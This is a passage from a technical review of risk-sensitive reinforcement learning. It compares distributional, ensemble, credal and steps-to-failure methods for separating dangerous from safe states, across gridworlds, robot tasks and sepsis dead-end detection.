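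The method assumes that the networks' errors are unrelated. If both networks overestimate every quantile by the same amount, the epistemic estimate is too low. The two networks also share their training targets, so disagreement about the next state does not carry over to the current state's estimate as it does in Bootstrapped DQN. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic estimate covers one step rather than the whole return, but argue that it still identifies less-visited actions.

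When choosing an action, their agent subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from the mean return. It then adds random noise in proportion to the epistemic uncertainty, which encourages it to try unfamiliar actions. On the windy cliff, the risky route is worth 4.8 on average and the safe one 4. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so the agent should prefer the safe route if it estimates a standard deviation above 1.6 for the risky one.

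The experiment compared four agents over 30 training runs each. They differed only in how they chose actions.

| Agent | Route learned | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN with ε-greedy exploration | Risky | Most, from the wind and from random moves |
| Uncertainty-aware, λ = 0 | Risky | Only from taking the risky route |
| Risk-averse, spread from one network | Safe, but learned later | More than with two networks |
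| Risk-averse, spread from both networks | Safe | Fewest |

The most useful comparison is between the two risk-averse agents. The one that relied on a single network's spread mistook uncertainty from missing data for chance, so it took longer to identify the safe route and fell more often before it did. But the test used a ten-cell grid with a single gamble, and it did not include Bootstrapped DQN. Falls also show which route an agent took, rather than how accurately it ranked the cells.

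### Optimistic and pessimistic ensembles

In the windy cliff experiment, missing data made actions more attractive, but an agent can also treat missing data as a reason for caution. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a robot with two policies, one that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns the robot to its starting position. Before each action, the reset policy's Q-values indicate whether the robot is likely to be able to return. If the value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over.

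If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this Q-value is the probability that the reset succeeds, apart from discounting. Similarly, rewards given only for failure yield the probability of failure.

The researchers tried three rules for combining the Q-functions in the agent's ensemble. In an example with a threshold of 0.4, five networks estimate the chance of a successful reset.

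| Rule | Abort if | Known trap (0.05 from all five) | New state (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | All estimates are below 0.4 | Abort | Continue |
| Realist | The mean is below 0.4 | Abort | Abort |
| Pessimistic | Any estimate is below 0.4 | Abort | Abort |

All three rules avoid a known trap, but in this example only the optimistic rule treats the new state differently. In a small gridworld, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently. The other two failed to solve the task at high thresholds. Their problem resembles that of the pacing island agent.

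In simulated robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference to the results, and using an ensemble mattered more. In a task where an arm pushes a puck, an agent with a single network failed to learn and still needed frequent manual resets of the environment. Agents with larger ensembles learned the task and needed slightly fewer manual resets. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that ensembles help mainly by making less biased predictions in new states.

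### Danger that the data have not shown

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) write in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that later research has mostly treated chance and missing data as separate problems. Risk-averse methods improve the worst returns under one model of the environment, while robust methods guard against a set of plausible models. Löhr and colleagues consider work by Rigter and colleagues (2023) the closest to their own because it handles both problems, using a probability distribution over models.

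Their own test is a driving task on a grid. A short route to the goal takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. About 27% of drives on this route end in a crash, but its expected reward of 20.4 is higher than the 14 that a safe detour always earns. The agents plan from a fixed dataset with 1,000 visits to each safe cell and between 1 and 50 visits to each hazard cell.

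From the visits to a cell, the method calculates a credal set, here the range of crash probabilities that explain the data reasonably well. If a cell has had $k$ visits and no crashes, the range runs from 0 up to

$$1 - 0.15^{1/k}$$

The credal set's upper limit on the crash probability is 85% after one visit without a crash, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The method differs most from resampling here. A hazard cell has a 43% chance of showing no crash in eight visits. Heads trained on those visits could all predict that the cell is safe, but the credal set still includes crash probabilities up to 21%.

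The experiment compared three agents over 150 data sets for each amount of hazard data, with 1,000 drives per data set. The agents with a CVaR objective tried to improve the worst 10% of outcomes. On the short route, all of these outcomes are crashes.

| Agent | Allows for unseen danger | Avoids known tail risk | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, single estimate per cell | No | No | 27% of drives, averaged over all amounts of data |
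| CVaR, single estimate per cell | No | Yes | Until the data showed enough crashes |
| CVaR, credal set per cell | Yes | Yes | None |

Only the agent that accounted for both unseen danger and known tail risk was safe at every level of data. The same was true on a larger map with rarer crashes, where the CVaR agent with single estimates still crossed the hazard in 73% of runs at 90 visits per hazard cell and became safe only at 167.

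A fourth agent, with credal sets but no CVaR objective, would have completed the comparison. Given enough data, it should learn that the short route earns more on average and take it. Löhr and colleagues do not report such an agent for this task, so the gridworld results don't directly show that credal sets alone are insufficient.

The result also depends on having plenty of data about the detour. With 1,000 visits to each of its 25 intermediate cells, the highest plausible chance of a crash somewhere along it is 4.6%. With 50 visits to each, that figure rises to 61%, and the safe route would look dangerous too. An agent that starts without data would face this problem everywhere.

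These agents also differ greatly from a DQN. They have the map and the rewards, count the crashes in each cell and plan a route from those counts. The experiment shows which information a safe choice requires, but it doesn't show that a network can learn that information from reward.

### Comparing the approaches

Few of these experiments compare the approaches directly. Clements and colleagues trained DQN, QR-DQN, Bootstrapped DQN and a risk-neutral version of their agent on five MinAtar games. Their agent scored highest, followed by QR-DQN. Osband and colleagues also compared ordinary, distributional and ensemble agents in their pole experiment. Both comparisons measured rewards, so neither shows which agent best separates risky states from safe ones. Mani and colleagues trained all three kinds of agent on their islands, but reported results only for DQN.

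| Approach | What it stores | Risk it can express | What researchers measured | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | One expected return per action | Failure probability, if failure alone brings reward | Low values everywhere on the four islands, but holes ranked below ice in FrozenLake | Actions with equal means look the same, whatever their risk |
| Distributional agents (C51, QR-DQN, IQN) | A return distribution per action | Chance of bad returns | IQN learned a cautious machine-replacement policy, but most of the largest predicted trade-offs in MinAtar were false | Missing data and training errors look like chance |
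| Bootstrapped ensembles | Several Q-values per action | Missing data about the expected return | Faster learning in Atari, and fewer manual resets in *Leave no Trace* | Heads agree about known danger, and may agree that a state is safe before its first failure |
| Distributional ensemble (Clements and colleagues) | Several sets of quantiles per action | Chance and missing data, separately | Fewest falls on the windy cliff | Covers missing data for one step only, and misses errors that the networks share |
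| Credal planner (Löhr and colleagues) | A range of crash probabilities per cell | Known tail risk and unseen danger | No crashes at any level of hazard data | Needs a known map and a well-sampled safe route |

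## When do agents learn to separate risky from safe states?

The credal planner used a map to avoid crashes. Several agents without a map have learned from rewards to value dangerous states below safe ones, or at least to get past the danger to a goal. Most of them explored more widely than Mani and colleagues' island agent or had an easier input than it did.

### A catastrophe at the end of a line

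*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest success. It trained a table-based Q-learning agent on a line of 1,000 positions. Reaching position 0, the catastrophe, ends the episode and has a value of −100. The reward for each move is the number of positions gained or lost. In one version, a safe action always gains 1, while a risky action gains 24 with probability 65% and otherwise loses 30.

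The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but the best policy avoids it on the 30 positions nearest the catastrophe. An agent that follows this policy never reaches the catastrophe, because a loss from position 31 takes it back only to position 1. Values near the catastrophe are still the lowest, because the agent has to take up to 30 steps that gain 1 each before it can use the risky action again.

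In the other version, both actions move the agent toward the catastrophe on average, so every policy eventually ends in it. Values are again lowest near position 0, because the catastrophe comes sooner there and discounting reduces its penalty less. Under the best policy, the probability of eventual failure is 0 everywhere in the first version and 1 everywhere in the second, so it does not separate positions by their distance from the catastrophe, as the correct values do.

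Chen ran 500,000 episodes per version. The learned state values correlated with the exact values at 0.980 in the first version and 1.000 in the second. The catastrophe in the second version had a value of −100,000, although no single move gained or lost more than 50 positions. A very large penalty therefore doesn't always stop an agent from separating states.

The conditions were close to ideal for learning to separate risky from safe states. Each episode started at a random position, the agent made half of its choices at random throughout training, and high initial values encouraged it to try both actions. The agent's value table also kept every position separate, and the position number was already the distance to the catastrophe. Chen leaves deep networks to future work.

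### DQNs among water and lava

Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQNs on Island Navigation six years before Mani and colleagues used it. They solved four tasks, each with its own goal cell and network. Their set-up was easier in several ways.

| | Karimpanal and colleagues | Mani and colleagues |
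|---|---|---|
| Input | A matrix with a code for each cell | An image of the grid |
| What one network had to learn | One island with one goal | Four islands with different goals |
| Random moves | Never below 10% | Rate not stated |
| Result of plain DQN | Solved the tasks | Paced near the start |

Karimpanal and colleagues then used the four sets of Q-values to protect a new agent. For each action, they measured how far its Q-value fell below that of the best action in the same state, as a share of the best value. In the earlier example of a cell beside the water, the best move is worth 0.9. A step back is worth 0.729, a shortfall of 19%, and a step into the water is worth −1, a shortfall of 211%. A step back can be the right move when the goal is elsewhere, but a step into the water is bad whatever the goal, so they looked for actions with a large shortfall in all four tasks and discouraged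 the new agent from trying them.

Over 15 runs, the new agent entered the water less often than an ordinary DQN and learned faster. This is indirect evidence that the original DQNs had learned from reward which moves lead into the water, because otherwise their values would have given little useful guidance. But the published results for the island cover only returns and water entries, not which moves the method flagged, and they concern single actions rather than whole cells.

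More recently, Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, trained a DQN to cross a grid with streams of lava. The agent saw an image of the full grid and could turn or move forward. It used double Q-learning and a replay buffer that favored transitions with large errors. On the map where the researchers tracked its movements, it visited every state and completed the task, but its average reward was lower on harder maps.

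The reward may explain why this agent kept exploring. Only the goal gave a reward, and stepping into lava ended the episode without a penalty. Until the agent finds the goal, falling into lava and pacing safely both return 0, so it has no reason to prefer pacing. On Mani and colleagues' islands, falling in carries a heavy penalty, so pacing is clearly better.

The lack of a penalty also makes this weaker evidence about risk. The DQN could learn that lava was bad only by losing the goal reward, and it entered lava much more often than agents with a safety mechanism. In three training runs, it explored a dangerous grid from images without getting stuck, but Doan and colleagues did not examine its Q-values, so their result doesn't show how well it ranked the cells.

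### Predicting death from hospital records

Geibel and Wysotzki proved that if failure is the only event with a reward, correct values give the probability of failure. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues applied this idea to intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They looked for medical dead ends, states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. The concept comes from their 2019 work on exploration.

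They trained two networks with double DQN and no discounting. The first received −1 when a patient died and 0 otherwise, so its correct value in a dead end is −1. The second received +1 when a patient recovered. It provided a check on the first network, which would be redundant if the estimates were perfect.

In a small gridworld called Life-Gate, the method worked almost as the theory predicts. In one zone, the agent eventually reached a "death gate" whatever it did, after a random number of steps. With values stored in a table, cutoffs of −0.7 for death and 0.7 for recovery separated most risky states from safe ones, even though training was incomplete.

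The hospital data covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each record listed, at four-hour intervals, 44 measurements and the doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, grouped into 25 possible treatments. Fatemi and colleagues flagged a patient's state by its median value across the treatments, because the median is less sensitive than the maximum to one badly estimated treatment. A red flag required a median below −0.25 from the first network and below 0.75 from the second. A yellow flag used looser limits of −0.15 and 0.85.

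| Red flags in the test data | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments flagged 24 hours before the end of the record | More than 12% | 0.6% |
| Patients flagged up to 48 hours before the end | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Patients who stayed flagged for more than 8 hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The values clearly separated many patients who died from those who survived, but they failed to flag most deaths two days in advance. The values also aren't literal probabilities, because the red threshold was −0.25 and a true dead end has a value of −1. Fatemi and colleagues note that deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values, which makes patients look safer than they are, and that the thresholds can compensate for this.

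A flag did not mean that death was unavoidable. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 test patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag, and 77 of them survived. Still, the death rate in this group was 49%, compared with 10% in the whole test set.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaced double DQN with IQN and the mean with CVaR. It also added a conservative penalty, which lowers the estimated values of treatments missing from the data. The data covered 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died. The new method raised its first flag 10 hours earlier on average than the old one.

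An earlier flag isn't necessarily better. CVaR can't exceed the mean of the same distribution, so using it with a fixed threshold flags all patients earlier. Killian and colleagues found that the flags came earlier by a very similar amount for patients who died and patients who survived. AUROC is a better test because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

| AUROC | Double DQN | IQN with CVaR |
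|---|---|---|
| Without the conservative penalty | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| With the conservative penalty | 0.769 | 0.791 |

Without the penalty, learning the distribution raised the score considerably. But adding the penalty to an ordinary double DQN helped almost as much, and with the penalty in place, learning the distribution added only 0.022. Much of the original weakness therefore seems to have come from optimistic estimates for rarely seen treatments, which an ordinary Q-network can also correct. These scores compare whole patient records, so they don't measure how well the method ranked individual states.

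The medical networks had advantages over the island agent. They learned from existing records and never chose a treatment, so low values could not narrow their experience. Fatemi and colleagues also reserved 2 of the 64 transitions in every training batch for the final transitions of patients who had died. In both studies, separate networks turned each patient's history into features for the value networks, which therefore did not have to learn these features from the reward for survival or death.

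Neither method is ready for use in hospitals. The 2021 study did not test its networks on another hospital's data, and Killian and colleagues do not claim that the flagged treatments caused harm.

### Counting the steps to failure

Mani and colleagues' remedy is a separate network, the steps-to-cost model, trained on labels that count the steps from each visited state to failure. If the agent fell into the water on its third action, the three states it passed through get the labels 3, 2 and 1. If it never failed, every state gets the largest label, the safety horizon, which was 40 or 80 steps in their robot and driving tasks.

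The model outputs a probability for each label. If a state $s$ has the label $\delta$, the training loss is

$$L = -\log p_\delta(s)$$

where $p_\delta(s)$ is the probability the model gave to that label. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each label occurs. For example, suppose an agent visits a cell four times. It fails one step later on two visits, three steps later on another, and not at all on the fourth. The best output is then 50% for one step, 25% for three steps and 25% for no failure. In practice, the model groups the steps in fours, so a horizon of 80 gives 20 outputs.

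These probabilities become part of the agent's input. They are added to the list of measurements if the state is such a list, or to the features extracted from the state if it is an image. The agent then trains as before. Unlike the intrinsic fear method of Lipton and colleagues, this doesn't lower the target for states near danger, so the agent can still learn that a dangerous route is worth taking.

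The table gives selected results, averaged over five runs.

| Agent and task | Performance without the model | With it | Failures or cost during training without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, turning a pen | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| CRPO, turning a pen | 7,893 | 8,800 | 5,752 | 4,626 |
| SauteRL, turning a pen | 3,831 | 4,094 | 9,100 | 6,316 |
| CPO, driving | 9% success | 47% success | 2,715 | 1,997 |

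The model increased CPO's return by 73% and reduced its pen drops by 28%. SauteRL, which adds the remaining failure budget to the state, also dropped the pen less often with the model, but its return improved by much less than the variation between runs.

Like CPO, the other agents in the table are constrained policy learners, not DQNs. The DQN that succeeded on the island task received the true distance to water, so the paper does not test whether the learned model would have been enough for a DQN to succeed.

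### New information or a better training signal?

The steps-to-cost labels come from failures the agent has already experienced, but the agent can still learn faster from them than from the penalty. If an agent walks ten steps and falls into the water, all ten states get a label at once, whereas in table-based Q-learning the penalty moves back only one step per update. The labels also record failures separately from rewards, so reaching a goal can't cancel them out.

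Mani and colleagues compared three versions of the extra input on CPO. A single estimate of the chance of failure under the current policy did not help, but a full distribution over the steps to failure did, even when the model learned it only from the current policy's own attempts. CPO trains on the same kind of data, so this improvement probably came from a more useful training signal. The version that also learned from older attempts did best, which suggests that remembering a wider range of states also helps.

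This conclusion is less certain because Mani and colleagues don't report a control in which the same small network learns to predict something unrelated to danger, such as the robot's next position. If that helped CPO just as much, the benefit would have come from having an extra prediction task rather than from learning about failure. They also don't report another useful test, which is to train CPO's own hidden layers to predict the labels without adding the predictions to its input.

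One experiment tested how the benefit changed with the agent's sensors. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, using laser distance readings, a depth image or a color image.

| Sensor | CPO's return | CPO's return with the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser distances | 6.45 | 11.63 | 5.18 |
| Depth image | 3.78 | 9.44 | 5.66 |
| Color image | 2.54 | 8.13 | 5.59 |

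The model's gain in points is almost the same for all three sensors. Its proportional gain rises sharply as the input becomes more complex, mostly because CPO does worse with images to begin with. Mani and colleagues conclude that the model becomes more important with more complex input. The model helps agents that learn from images, but the results are only weak evidence that its main benefit is making images easier to read.

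The model can also help with a new task. Mani and colleagues trained it on a task where a robot had to press buttons, then froze it and used it on one where the robot had to reach a goal. CPO learned the new task faster with this model than without one. A model trained from scratch on the new task eventually gave better results, because the hazards were distributed differently in the two tasks.

The labels have limits too. At the start of a long one-way track that leads to a cliff, failure may already be certain, but the model labels the state safe if the cliff is beyond its horizon. An undiscounted value that counts only failures would be −1 there. The model also treats all failures as equally bad.

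### Safety critics and other warning signals

A safety critic is a separate value function that estimates future failures. Designers often use it to block actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. This can keep an agent safer but limits what it can discover. In experiments by Mani and colleagues, an agent with a conservative safety critic met its cost limits better than another agent, CVPO, but performed worse at its task. Adding the steps-to-cost model helped both agents learn faster.

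Whether a threshold on the critic's value can separate dead ends from safe states depends on which policy the critic evaluates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) considers a critic that assigns 1 to failure and discounts later failures by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. If an agent always fails within $H$ steps of entering a dead end, a critic for the safest policy assigns at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ to every dead end and 0 to every safe state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, any threshold between 0 and about 0.39 separates them.

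If the critic instead evaluates the agent's ordinary policy, a safe state can also get a high risk score because that policy is likely to make a mistake there. For example, a car may still have time to brake even though its current policy would usually crash. Blocking the agent from such states stops it from learning to handle them. The paper points out this problem in an earlier method, Recovery RL, which can treat safe but rarely explored states as dead ends.

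Doan and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they used the method of Karimpanal and colleagues as a filter in the lava grids. The filter treated any action with a below-average value in its state as unsafe and usually replaced it. Every state has such an action unless all its action values are equal, even if nothing dangerous is nearby. The agent with the filter stayed near the start and earned no reward, while the DQN without it reached the goal. An overcautious filter can therefore produce the behaviour Mani and colleagues saw on the island without any fault in the agent's own values.

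To fix this, Doan and colleagues trained an image encoder to tell whether a state was next to lava. Training moved the encodings of two states closer together if both were safe or both were unsafe, and further apart otherwise. The filter intervened only if the current state's encoding was close to those of known unsafe states. The agent reached the goal and entered lava less often than the plain DQN. A plot of the encodings shows the two groups clearly separated on the map used for training. This suggests that a small network can detect nearby danger in an image if it is trained directly to make that distinction.

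Some warning signals don't depend on failures. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made an agent more cautious in unfamiliar states by lowering the fraction of outcomes used to calculate CVaR. They measured familiarity by how well one network had learned to predict the output of another, fixed network. In simulated walking tasks, this reduced failures by up to a factor of seven compared with a constant CVaR level. The approach assumes that an agent visits dangerous states less often than safe ones. A familiar hazard would no longer trigger extra caution, though the return distribution might still reflect it.

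Another option is terminal-state prediction, which trains a network to estimate how soon an episode will end. It needs no failure labels, but an episode on the island can end either in the water or at the goal, so the network could make the same prediction for a cell beside the goal as for one beside the water. The prediction is more useful in a walking task where an episode ends early only if the robot falls. The two medical networks avoid the ambiguity by predicting death and recovery separately.

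### How the successful cases differ

The next table compares the agents that learned without a separate warning signal in their input.

| Agent | Experience | Input | Reward for failure | Separate value for failure | Evidence of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's Q-table | Random starts, half of choices random | Position on a line | −100 or −100,000 | No | Close match with exact values |
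| Karimpanal and colleagues' DQNs | At least 10% random moves | Matrix, one island | Not stated | No | Indirect, from their use in guiding a new agent |
| Doan and colleagues' DQN | Visited every state on one map | Image | None | No | Completed the task, but values not examined |
| Fatemi and colleagues' networks | Hospital records that include deaths | Features from another network | −1, with no other rewards | Yes | Flagged far more of the patients who died |
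| Mani and colleagues' DQN | Soon limited to a few cells | Image, four islands | Heavy penalty | No | Uniformly low values reported |

Too many things differ between these cases to identify a single cause of success, but some explanations are less likely than others. Chen's agent separated risky from safe states using one value for both rewards and failures, so a separate output for failures can help but isn't always necessary. Doan and colleagues' DQN learned from images, so images alone don't force an agent to retreat. A heavy penalty didn't stop Chen's agent, but that agent stored its values in a table, so the penalty couldn't spread to other states through shared weights.

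Broad experience is the most consistent difference between the agents that succeed and those that fail. Every successful agent in the table kept exploring or learned from data that someone else had collected, and the agents in RiskyGrid also saw gambles of many sizes. Starting the island DQN in a random dry cell each episode would test this explanation, because it would broaden the agent's experience without changing the image, the network or the penalty.
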